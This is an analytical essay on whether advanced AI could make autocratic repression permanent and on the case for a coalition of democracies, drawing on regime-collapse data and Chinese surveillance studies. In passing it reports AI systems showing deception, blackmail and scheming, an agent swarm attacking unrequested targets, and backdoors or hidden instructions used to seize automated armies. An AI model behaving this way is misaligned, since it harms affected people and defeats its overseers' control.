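# The fear of permanent AI-enabled repression as a case for a coalition of democracies

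## The argument in outline

Since 2023, some AI researchers, strategists and company executives have argued that advanced artificial intelligence could let a dictatorship control its population permanently, and that democracies should form a coalition to stay ahead in developing it. The most prominent is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. They are mostly concerned about China. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranked China second only to the United States in AI and wrote that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) has the clearest path to an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare".

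The argument combines a prediction that AI could make repression permanent with a recommendation that democracies form a coalition in response. Some critics accept most of the prediction but dispute the recommendation.

### Powerful AI, compute and export controls

Amodei is worried about what he calls "powerful AI", which would be more capable than the models available when he wrote. It would outperform top human experts in most fields and could do anything a person can do at a computer, from writing software to ordering materials and directing laboratory experiments. It could work on a task for days or weeks without supervision. It would have no body, but it could operate robots and other machines remotely. The chips used to train it could then run millions of copies, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, on separate tasks or together. Amodei calls this "a country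 of geniuses in a datacenter". In January 2026 he thought it might be only one to two years away, but that it might also take considerably longer. Other writers use "superintelligence" or "transformative AI" for something similar or stronger. A frontier model, by contrast, is one of the most capable models at a given time.

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Models improve fairly predictably as developers use more of it, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, attributes most past gains in capability to compute. Companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands produce the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories have talent, cheap energy and plenty of data, but too few chips. The paper cites an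 estimate that the Chinese technology company Huawei would produce 4% as much processing power in 2026 as the American chip designer Nvidia.

Export controls are legal limits on selling chips, chip-making tools or related services to certain countries. The United States has used them against China under three successive administrations. They matter to the argument because they give governments a practical way to withhold these goods and services. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a US Senate committee on Anthropic's behalf, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

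People in this debate call that gap a lead, meaning the time by which one side's best AI is ahead of the other's, usually measured in months. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at several months at least, and wanted policies that would extend it to between 12 and 24 months. A figure in months leaves out a lot. Bauschard (2026) objects in *The Race to What?* that one country might have the best model while another uses AI in more of its factories, vehicles and hospitals.

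### The political terms

An autocracy is a state whose rulers cannot lose office through free and fair elections. Repression is rulers' use of surveillance, censorship, punishment or force to prevent opposition. By this definition, elected governments can also practise repression, for example by spying on their opponents to keep them weak.

Repression is permanent, as the term is used here, when revolt, reform, succession and outside pressure are all unlikely to end it. It need not last forever. Lock-in is the broader term for any state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becoming extremely hard to reverse.

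Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind others. A group of countries might lack that right even if it had the power to keep advanced chips from everyone else and had persuaded most people that it was entitled to.

In AI safety, loss of control means a situation in which AI systems pursue aims of their own and people can no longer correct or stop them. Most proponents of a coalition also take this danger seriously, which complicates their case, because the systems they want democracies to build first might escape control.

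### Five premises and a conclusion

None of the proponents numbers the steps, but their reasoning comes to this:

1. AI removes limits that have always restrained repression.
2. The result could be permanent.
3. An autocracy ahead in AI would extend repression beyond its borders.
4. A coalition of democracies with a lead could prevent this at acceptable risk.
5. The coalition's members can be trusted with that power and are entitled to use it.

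Conclusion: democracies should form a coalition and keep a lead.

The limits in the first premise are mainly human. Rulers have needed soldiers, police and informers to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei argues that there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be, and that a state that used machines as enforcers would not face those limits.

The second premise, that AI could make repression permanent, is a separate claim, because a regime could become much harsher without becoming more durable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made it in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that past dictatorships "were never permanent", but that superintelligence could remove practically every threat that has brought one down. He says he does not know what the right values are, and therefore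 wants societies to remain able to discover their mistakes.

The third premise is that AI-enabled repression in one country could threaten others. Proponents say an autocracy might sell or give its surveillance tools to other autocrats, or use its advantage in AI to dominate other countries. Amodei illustrates the second possibility in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) by imagining a virtual country of 100 million geniuses that assigns ten million to military strategy, ten million to making drones, and so on. He compares a nation with powerful AI, facing one three years behind, to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. Together, the second and third premises imply that the worst case is a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

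Amodei argues that repression could last indefinitely even without conquest. Several great powers might each have powerful AI, with none able to defeat the others, and each might still hold down its own population. He compares this to the rival blocs in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A balance of power would protect the democracies in that world, but not people living under the autocracies. The conclusion therefore has a modest form, in which the coalition defends its members and other countries against autocratic power, and a more ambitious one, in which it also limits what autocracies do at home. Amodei wants both. The ambitious form demands more of the coalition and requires a stronger justification for acting.

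The fourth premise is that a lead would work and that pursuing one would not cause something comparably bad, such as a war or a loss of control. Proponents think a lead makes loss of control less likely. Aschenbrenner argues that a country two months ahead would have to rush, while a country two years ahead could "cash in" some of its advantage and slow down for safety work at the critical moment. Amodei also argues against settling for parity, because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI, and whoever gets that loop running first may pull away from everyone else.

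The last premise also contains two claims, that a government can be trusted and that it has the right to decide for other nations. Either could be true without the other. Amodei does not assume that democracies are trustworthy. He ranks the actors he worries about by severity, with the CCP first and "democracies competitive in AI" second. He also includes AI companies, which he admits is awkward for the head of one. He proposes that democracies should use AI for national defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

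### Who has made the argument

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, made an early, related argument. His 2023 article in the *Journal of Democracy*, *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, called for a group of democracies to work together on defensive AI, but not to compete for supremacy over a rival state. He was thinking mainly of "rogue AIs", systems that carry out harmful goals whether or not anyone intends them to. He also feared that governments would use AI to strengthen their hold on power, and he expected authoritarian regimes to make unsafe decisions about it. But the laboratories in his plan would be independent non-profit organisations, under rules that forbade them to seek military or economic dominance, because he thought that seeking it would start an arms race.

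In 2024, Aschenbrenner argued that "an alliance of democracies" with a healthy lead was the main hope, perhaps the only one, for getting through the arrival of superintelligence safely. He wanted the United States to use that lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world. He thought an early treaty with China was unrealistic, since both sides would know that a side that fell months behind might never catch up.

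Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* followed in October 2024. The essay is mostly about AI's possible benefits for medicine and economic development, but it also raised the possibility of AI-assisted regimes that their subjects could hardly reform or overthrow. It proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains a lead and uses it as both threat and inducement. Anthropic then took up the theme in its public statements. After the international AI summit in Paris in early 2025, its *Paris AI Summit* statement said that the central subjects of the next summit should include the need for democracies to keep the lead.

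Amodei returned to the argument three times during 2026. In the January essay he gave his fullest account of the danger and hoped that a coalition with "predominance in powerful AI" could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. In June he wrote of "potentially permanent forms of autocratic repression" and proposed a policy programme in which coalition members would share the AI supply chain and deny it to adversaries. He wanted membership to become attractive enough that, ideally, the whole world would join.

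The September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, changed the emphasis. Amodei had been alarmed by how fast AI was now helping to improve AI, and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies make models more capable at a slower rate. Companies in democracies would agree on limits among themselves, and democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He still treated China as a constraint. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei held that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", and by Bauschard's account he thinks democracies can safely slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

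Anthropic has a financial interest in this argument. Export controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and in the better of the two futures that its May 2026 paper describes, Chinese AI firms no longer compete for customers outside a narrow group of autocracies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) noted that Amodei was calling for restraint while his company was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Anthropic has also turned away some business on the same grounds. Chhabra told the Senate that since September 2025 the company has refused to serve companies under majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world. Anthropic's commercial motive is a reason to look for support from people who do not share it, though it does not make the argument wrong.

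### Who objects

Those who fear a race think that pursuing a lead could cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. Bauschard warns that China could attack before the American advantage becomes unassailable, and the physicist Max Tegmark argued against the entente strategy because hurried developers could lose control of their systems. Those who doubt the democracies say that elected governments might turn the same tools on their own citizens, or stop being democratic while they hold them, a possibility Bengio built his plan around.

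For countries outside the coalition, the complaint is about who decides. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* accepts Amodei's view of the scale of the danger and concludes from it that authority over the most dangerous systems belongs with a body with legitimacy beyond any one coalition, with the United Nations involved. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, makes the complaint more bluntly in a blog post that Zhang (2026) translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu wants the best AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply it that way.

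The remaining critics reject the nationalist framing itself. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Aschenbrenner's account "national securitisation", meaning that it presents AI as a threat to the nation's survival and so justifies extraordinary measures. The essay contends that this framing makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter to Singapore's Straits Times, a freelance policy adviser makes the more practical point that a government that has just been called authoritarian and a grave danger is unlikely to negotiate.

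## How AI could make repression permanent

Dictatorships can end when soldiers refuse to shoot, colleagues stage a coup, a successor changes course, crowds fill the streets, or another country intervenes. AI could make repression permanent only if it blocked most of these routes without opening new ones.

The historical record suggests that rulers have most to fear from people close to them. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 democratic and autocratic regimes from 1789 to 2016. They ended most often through coups and changes that the rulers themselves steered. Popular uprisings brought down fewer regimes than wars between states, though uprisings became more frequent in the last decade of the data. An AI tool that only deterred popular uprisings would therefore leave a ruler exposed to generals and ministers.

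### Permanence as a matter of degree

The usual measure of a regime's security is its hazard rate, the chance that it collapses in a given year. If that chance stays constant at h, the regime lasts 1/h years on average, and its chance of surviving n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. A regime with a 5% yearly chance of collapse lasts 20 years on average and has about an 8% chance of surviving 50 years. At 0.1%, it lasts 1,000 years on average and has about a 61% chance of surviving 500 years.

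Real autocracies have been much less secure than that. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identifies 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. About 2% of monarchies and about 13% of military regimes collapsed each year. The table shows what those rates would mean if they stayed constant, alongside the two invented examples.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Average life | Chance of surviving 50 years | Chance of surviving 500 years |
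|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (military regimes) | 8 years | 0.1% | practically none |
| 5% (example) | 20 years | 8% | practically none |
| 2% (monarchies) | 50 years | 36% | practically none |
| 0.1% (example) | 1,000 years | 95% | 61% |

Repression often continues after a regime ends. More than half of the collapses that Geddes and colleagues recorded led to another autocracy, as when clerics replaced the Shah of Iran in 1979. If regimes had a 5% chance of collapsing each year and half of the collapses only changed the rulers, the average wait for something other than autocracy would be 40 years rather than 20. New rulers might also inherit their predecessors' drones and surveillance files.

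Assuming a constant rate errs in the other direction, because collapses cluster. By Djuve and colleagues' count, between 1% and 5% of regimes broke down each year from 1880 to the First World War, but about 20% did in 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe. A regime that faces a 0.1% chance of collapse in ordinary years and a 20% chance in one year out of every fifty has about a 7% chance of surviving 500 years. To make repression permanent, AI would have to protect rulers in the worst years, when several things go wrong together.

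A totalitarian regime with a small chance of being overthrown would be nearly as alarming as a permanent one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses the problems that would follow if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. It counts a stable worldwide totalitarian regime among them, even if a successful revolution remained possible but very unlikely.

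### Soldiers and police

The four tools that worry Amodei most are fully autonomous weapons, AI surveillance, AI propaganda and AI advice on strategy. The weapons would replace human enforcers. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones, each with powerful AI on board and all coordinated by a still more powerful AI. He thinks they could defeat any army and also follow every citizen around. He points to the war in Ukraine as a sign that drone warfare has arrived, but adds that the drones there are not yet fully autonomous and are a tiny fraction of what powerful AI might allow.

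*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the enforcer argument in terms of bargaining. A dictator has to share power and money with his supporters because they can desert or overthrow him. If AI systems did their work and obeyed only him, he would no longer have to.

In Leipzig, East Germany, for example, enforcers did not shoot when about 70,000 people marched for political reform on 9 October 1989. The authorities had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen, and three days before the march a militia commander had written in the local newspaper that his men were ready to defend socialism with weapons. Some of the militiamen stayed away. Three local party secretaries joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. The district's acting party chief, Helmut Hackenberg, telephoned Berlin for instructions, did not get a decision in time, and pulled his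 forces back. The country's leader, Erich Honecker, lost office within ten days, and the Berlin Wall opened a month after the march.

The 1989 Leipzig protest only partly supports the argument that repression depends on willing enforcers. Unlike human enforcers, drones could not have stayed at home or had neighbours in the crowd. But nobody in Berlin gave a final order to shoot. Party officials were waiting for a telephone call, and drones awaiting the same order would not have fired either. The outcome also depended on the Soviet Union, which had sent tanks into East Berlin in 1953 but kept its troops in their barracks in 1989.

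Automation might still have changed the decision in Berlin. Leaders who doubt that their troops will obey have a reason not to order a crackdown, since an open refusal would expose their weakness, and reliable machines would remove that worry.

Rulers' dependence on human enforcers often fails to protect anyone, however. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded an army group near Beijing, refused to lead it against protesters. His superiors replaced him, and in June the army killed hundreds of people, possibly many more. So automation would remove a safeguard that has sometimes worked, mostly when the rulers themselves were undecided.

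### Rivals and successors

Bryan Caplan, an economist, thought the weak point was the leadership. His chapter "The totalitarian threat", in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), covers regimes that try to remake people, such as Stalin's and Mao's, rather than ordinary authoritarian governments, which he considered durable already. Stalin and Mao held power securely until they died, even while millions starved. In Caplan's view, their systems softened because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy after Mao's death, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms escaped his control and ended the Soviet Union.

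Caplan doubted that better surveillance would make totalitarianism last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet government needed to jail only a few thousand dissidents a year to keep the population in fear. Caplan thought the main threat to such a regime was a closet sceptic rising through the party, whom cameras would not detect. He thought brain scans or genetic screening might, and that life extension could delay a sceptic's succession by keeping one leader alive indefinitely.

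Caplan did not list AI among these technologies, but the surveillance that Amodei describes would serve a similar purpose. An AI system would break into computer systems, read everyone's messages and list the people who disagree with the government, even those who had never said or done anything to show it. Police could use such a system on ministers as easily as on students. If it worked, Caplan's main reason for thinking surveillance unimportant would no longer hold.

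An AI system that screens officials for disloyalty would have to be extremely accurate to make repression permanent. Suppose that 1,000 of a party's 100,000 officials are secret sceptics, and that the system classifies 99% of people correctly. It would identify 990 of the sceptics but also wrongly flag 990 loyal officials. A ruler like Stalin might accept those false accusations. But ten sceptics would remain, presumably the ones who were best at hiding, and in the Soviet Union one reformer at the top was enough to loosen repression.

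### Ordinary people

To revolt, people have to discover that others share their anger and then act at the same time. Djuve and colleagues mention the theory that economic crises help people do this because everyone sees them at once. Surveillance could let the police act while the anger is still private, before people protest. Amodei expects that a system reading billions of conversations could detect pockets of disloyalty as they form and stamp them out before they grow. The effects researchers have measured so far come from much weaker tools.

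Propaganda might stop the anger from forming. Amodei imagines an AI agent that gets to know someone over several years and uses what it learns to shape all their opinions. He thinks this could effectively brainwash many people, perhaps most. He cites as evidence "AI psychosis", in which chatbots appear to feed delusions, and people's attachment to AI companions. This evidence shows that some users are susceptible, but not that a government could choose what most of its population believes, particularly when people know who supplies the agent.

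If the propaganda did work, the regime might need little violence. Caplan made this point about psychiatric drugs and genetic engineering, and compared the result to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where people want to do what their government asks. That lock-in would be especially secure because nobody would be trying to escape.

People could also use AI against the state. Caplan noted that photocopiers and fax machines had helped people behind the Iron Curtain learn about the outside world and organise resistance, though he did not expect future technology to do the same. Against such hopes, Amodei argues that only comparably powerful AI can counter powerful AI, and that people living under an autocracy would not have any. The prospects for resistance depend largely on whether he is right about access. A government that controls the large data centres could run millions of copies of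 a model, while its opponents could probably run a few at most, in secret.

### One world regime or several

Foreign countries can overthrow a totalitarian regime, but Caplan was more interested in how their existence weakens its officials' faith in it. Party officials who travelled could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime could cut off contact, as North Korea did, but then it could not borrow ideas and would fall behind its rivals, perhaps far enough for one of them to remove it at little risk.

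Powerful AI might free them from that choice. A closed country with many AI systems doing research could make its own discoveries, so its officials would have less need to go abroad. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that once robots can build more robots and factories, an authoritarian state might even outgrow the democracies, because it could reinvest more of its output and ignore environmental rules. Officials who looked abroad might then see nothing to envy, which would undercut Caplan's assumption that free societies are visibly more successful.

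A totalitarian government of the whole world would not face the choice. It would have no neighbours to invade it or make it look bad, so it could stagnate safely. Caplan put the chance that such a government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for another thousand at 5%. His estimate dropped to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and rose to 25% if it fell to one. He admitted that the figures involved guesswork, but the gap between them shows how much he thought the existence of other countries mattered. He worried that a world government which began democratically could later decay, with nobody outside left to help. His reasoning raises a problem for Amodei's hope that the whole world might eventually join the coalition, at least if the coalition grew into something like a government.

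Caplan also thought that a world of a few rival totalitarian blocs could last, and this is the Orwellian arrangement that Amodei fears. Officials in each bloc would see only misery in the others and would stay loyal because they had an external enemy.

This arrangement is probably less secure than a single world regime. If three blocs each had an independent 0.1% chance of collapse per year, the chance that at least one would fall within 500 years would be about 78%, compared with 39% for a single regime. A country that liberalised would also begin to make the rest look bad. But a bloc that fell far behind might be easily conquered, which would bring the world closer to a single government. The AI strategic adviser that Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck", after the nineteenth-century German chancellor, could help rulers manage these rivalries, but it would be less of an advantage if every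 bloc had one.

### Making a regime's aims last

To last for centuries, a regime would need to keep the same goals as well as its power, but officials change their minds or raise children who disagree with them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI could preserve a regime's values much as scriptures and constitutions have held religions and states together, except that AI could also act on those values. A ruler could save a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing the AI workforce with fresh copies of it. The paper also describes treaties that machines would enforce indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret them, and technology that people could use to make their own beliefs, or their children's, much harder to change.

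The paper refers readers to a longer treatment, *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that AI able to do any human job would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values and build institutions that would competently pursue those values for millions of years, perhaps trillions. Computers can copy digital information and correct errors in it almost without limit, so an AI system's aims need not fade between generations as a party's ideology does. An institution could keep copies in many places, so that no local disaster could destroy them all, and restore the original whenever a working copy began to drift. If AI did all the essential work, no person could obstruct the institution. If it also had unchallenged economic and military power, the main remaining threats would be very large natural catastrophes and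 other civilisations.

Their argument is about what would be feasible, and it depends on two large conditions: that developers learn to give AI systems exactly the aims they intend, and that some institution becomes dominant. Others who take lock-in seriously have been cautious about it. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* calls the idea of societies that stay stable for billions of years one of the weakest points in the blog's case for the importance of this century. The author describes his earlier discussion as "pretty hand-wavy" and says it rested on some informal notes by Riedel, not an in-depth technical report.

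A ruler would also have to want to make repression permanent. If the AI obeys whoever holds the highest office, a reformer who reaches that office can order it to stop. An AI that holds to the founder's values whatever later leaders say would prevent this, but the founder may have to give up the ability to change its instructions himself. Dictators have usually disliked being bound, even by their own constitutions, though one might accept it late in life, when he cared more about his legacy than his freedom of action.

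### Whether AI could make autocracies less secure

The same technology might shorten a dictator's rule, most obviously because he might be unable to control it. Amodei says that AI systems are unpredictable and hard to control, and that developers have already observed behaviours including deception, blackmail and scheming. If a dictator replaced his soldiers with such systems, nobody yet knows how to guarantee that they would obey him. If he lost control of them completely, his regime might end, but his subjects would not necessarily be free. He could reduce the risk by using weaker systems and keeping more people in the chain of command, but this would also preserve more of the old limits on repression.

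Someone else might also take over the ruler's machines, however reliable they are. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that automated armies could make coups more likely. An insider could add hidden instructions, the company that built the system could leave a backdoor, or a foreign power could seize it in a cyberattack. A conspirator normally needs to win over many officers, but with an automated army a few engineers might be enough. The ruler could guard against this by requiring several officials to approve every important order, but then each of them would regain the power to refuse.

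This objection is a good reason to doubt that any particular dictator would be safe. It gives less reason to expect repression to end, since the people who took over the machines could use them in the same way. Such coups could happen in democracies too.

Workers made redundant by AI might pose a more familiar threat to an autocracy. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. An autocracy that automated its economy would have many angry people with time to protest. Djuve and colleagues found that regimes were more likely to break down when incomes were low and growth was slow or negative, and that poverty was strongly related to uprisings in particular.

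But the same findings suggest how a regime might cope. Amodei thinks that powerful AI could raise economic growth to 10–20% a year, which would give rulers plenty of money to buy support. Redundant workers would also have lost their strongest means of pressure, the strike. In 1980 strikes in Poland's shipyards forced the Communist government to accept an independent trade union, Solidarity, because the country needed the ships and other goods that strikers had stopped making. A government whose factories run without people can ignore a strike. The most dangerous period for the regime would probably come earlier, after AI had taken many jobs but while the police were still human and had unemployed relatives.

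No regime can foresee every shock, and dictatorships have been particularly bad at it. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Caplan blames the concentration of power, which lets one man's peculiarities decide the fate of millions, and subordinates' fear of reporting bad news. He allows that such regimes can be effective once they take a problem seriously, citing the speed of the Soviet nuclear weapons programme.

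An AI adviser might correct some of this, since it could read far more reports than any ministry and would have no reason to fear prison. It could also warn its ruler about the rare bad years that matter so much to a regime's survival. But the ruler would choose how to train it. Amodei's list of troublesome AI behaviours includes sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, and a leader who punished frank ministers might well prefer a sycophantic adviser.

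## What AI has done for autocratic governments so far

Autocratic governments have so far used AI mainly to recognise faces and censor what people write, and more recently to search police records. None yet has an army of autonomous drones or a system that can detect disloyalty that people have never expressed, so the evidence covers only the milder parts of the argument. Most of it comes from China, where researchers can compare hundreds of local governments that bought the technology at different times.

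### Facial recognition and local unrest

After unrest in a Chinese city, the local police tend to buy more facial recognition. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition software. One police department ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

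When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government between province and county, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies), police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. But a boom town might have both more protests and a richer police force. To account for this, the economists also measured the effect using only the unrest that local weather helped to predict, since weather can keep people at home or cause hardship that leads them to protest. This effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

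It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest. Police buy these systems where there has been unrest, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of it. Beraja and colleagues instead looked at periods when the weather made unrest more likely. They found that the weather had less effect on unrest in prefectures whose police already owned more facial recognition. One extra standard deviation of past purchases cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, and by about half where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras. Cameras without the software did not reduce unrest. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other civilian bodies had no clear effect either, which makes it less likely that well-run cities simply had both more AI and less anger.

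The figure of a quarter is rough, as its standard error implies a 95% range from about zero to almost a half. The police also chose where to buy, so other differences between prefectures could explain part of the result. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests. The rest were demands or threats (of a boycott, for example), although the results were similar for each kind.

The study also found that a year after buying facial recognition, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. This is some support for the claim that AI reduces a ruler's need for human enforcers, but the need is far from gone, since a smaller police force can still refuse an order.

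The purchases helped the suppliers too. In the two years after a company won its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Around half of these were for commercial customers. Companies that won civilian government contracts in prefectures with similar unrest generally gained less. Beraja and colleagues think police contracts give companies money and large amounts of data, which they can use to develop other products. If they are right, government spending on repression also helps fund new technology that makes repression easier.

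This counts against the hope that dictatorships will fall behind because they stifle new ideas, at least in facial recognition, which is unusually useful to the police. The economists could not tell whether the boom in facial recognition drew resources from other kinds of AI. They also do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

### Arrests, welfare and fear

A ruler who cannot tell which citizens are dangerous has to keep most of them reasonably content. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) argues that digital surveillance is cheaper, because it lets the police identify the few people most likely to organise a protest and arrest them before they do.

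Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance programme that reached some Chinese counties before others. The first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. A second phase added street cameras.

Counties that had completed the first phase spent between 4% and 12% more on public security than they would have without it. Police in counties that received the cameras early made about 0.1 more political arrests per year, compared with an average of 0.13, which Xu describes as almost a doubling. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in counties with early surveillance, as the theory predicted.

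Even so, Xu's data contain only 4,531 political detentions over 12 years, or about 380 a year in a country of 1.4 billion people. Human rights groups compiled the lists and must have missed many cases, but the small number fits Caplan's point that the later Soviet government had to jail few dissidents.

By 2017 the difference in arrests between the two groups of counties had disappeared. Xu could not tell whether this was because the police had already arrested most of the local dissidents or because people had learned to hide from the cameras. The first explanation would be better news for a regime that wanted to last. Much of the technology was also fairly ordinary. The first phase relied on databases and identity checks, and facial recognition came later.

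Surveillance can also work without arrests if it frightens people into staying at home. In a talk listed in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu reported that experiments, a national survey and a study of the aftermath of the 2015 Tianjin explosion all pointed to less political participation under digital surveillance. Xu expected that governments could expand digital surveillance quickly without much resistance because people hardly notice it.

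Fear of surveillance may wear off, however. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that people in China follow everyday rules more closely when they know they are on camera, but that they get used to the cameras and reassess the risk of disobeying. If that also applies to protest, a regime would have to keep punishing people to remind everyone else that the threat was real.

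### Xinjiang

China has used surveillance most harshly in Xinjiang, the western region where most Uyghurs, a largely Muslim minority, live. By many estimates the authorities detained a million or more people there from 2017. They used a police system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), to help choose whom to detain. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) describe in *From Democracies to Autocracies* how it combined medical and biometric records, utility data, people's locations, digital communications and databases of second-hand cars. Some of the cameras that fed it used software meant to pick out Uyghurs. Officials could add reports that someone had donated to a mosque or preached without permission.

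According to a leaked official bulletin published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

The surveillance technology was advanced, but the method of choosing whom to detain was crude. According to investigations that Sania and colleagues cite, the platform used simple rules rather than machine-learning predictions to decide on detentions, and the signs of criminality included facial expressions and changes in skin pores. A government willing to lock up a large part of a minority does not need accurate predictions, but mistakes would matter much more to a ruler screening his own generals.

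Xinjiang's system also needed a lot of people. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold, who study Chinese security policy, counted roughly 100,000 security jobs that the region advertised in about a year from 2016. Police staffed checkpoints, visited homes and guarded the camps, and there is little sign that many of them refused. Xinjiang therefore shows how much repression willing people can carry out with the help of machines, but not that a government could do without those people. The fall in police hiring that Beraja and colleagues found may not apply in Xinjiang, because their main analysis excluded provincial governments' contracts and Xinjiang's provincial government issued almost 40% of the region's police AI contracts.

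### Language models in censorship and policing

Since 2023 China has added language models, the technology behind chatbots, to its system of control. Developers must build censorship into them. Under a national standard issued in 2025, they must test each model on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 types of risk. The model must decline at least 95% of the forbidden questions but fewer than 5% of the acceptable ones. A companion set of test questions treats "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values.

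In *The party's AI*, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works on pictures. They work with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, and the Human Rights Foundation paid for the report. They asked four Chinese models and two American ones to describe about 200 images, most of them politically sensitive.

How often Alibaba's Qwen model answered prompts with sensitive images depended on the language and on who hosted the model. It answered fewer than 30% through Alibaba's international service. Through an American host, it answered 98% of prompts in English, 80% in Simplified Chinese and 65% in Traditional Chinese. Some of the censorship therefore came from filters around the model, and some was probably in the model itself. Alibaba's service also blocked some pictures of protests unrelated to China, including Black Lives Matter demonstrations.

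When Ryan and colleagues showed Baidu's Ernie a photograph of a London protest by Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, its English description mentioned the Chinese government's persecution of the group. Its description in Simplified Chinese included an instruction to resist "the infiltration of cults". This is a familiar kind of propaganda that repeats the official position to everyone who asks in Chinese, unlike the personalised persuasion that Amodei fears.

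AI now does much of the work of removing banned posts, often within seconds, but human censors are still necessary. Ryan and colleagues read more than 100 job advertisements for censors and concluded that companies still want people for their political and cultural judgement. Chinese engineers have compared the work to a game of Whac-a-Mole, because users keep inventing euphemisms. Ryan and colleagues expect future systems to need fewer people.

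Members of small minorities in China may become easier to monitor. Commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan too poorly for effective monitoring, and companies have little reason to improve their models' grasp of these languages. The Chinese government is therefore paying for models that can monitor text, audio and video in both languages, as well as in Mongolian and Korean.

Most of the evidence on policing comes from officials describing their own work. A police newspaper reported in 2020 that Hangzhou's system had recognised a fugitive in the street and officers had arrested him within 17 minutes. In February 2025 Hangzhou added a model from DeepSeek to help process its data, and many police bureaus announced similar plans that year. A town in Shanghai ordered a system from Baidu to raise an alarm when crowds gathered. Ryan and colleagues warn that officials and suppliers benefit from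 exaggerating, and that some of these capabilities may be marketing. They think police use of generative AI is still at an early stage.

### Protests that surveillance did not prevent

In late November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against the government's strict Covid lockdowns, some of them holding up blank sheets of paper. China is probably the most heavily watched country in the world, but its surveillance was more useful for finding the protesters afterwards than for preventing the protests. According to Ryan and colleagues, the police traced even people who had covered their faces and had no contact with an officer, then visited them at home and warned them never to protest again.

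The visits may have deterred later protests, but they came too late to save the policy. On 7 December the government dropped most of its lockdown rules, which gave the protesters much of what they had asked for. It had reasons besides the protests, including a weak economy and a variant of the virus that was spreading despite the controls.

Officials introduced Sfera, a facial-recognition system in the Moscow metro, as a convenient way to pay fares. By 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests, according to reports that Sania and colleagues cite. Many former protesters also said that police arrested them shortly before public holidays, when no protest had begun. Xu's theory predicts such preemptive arrests.

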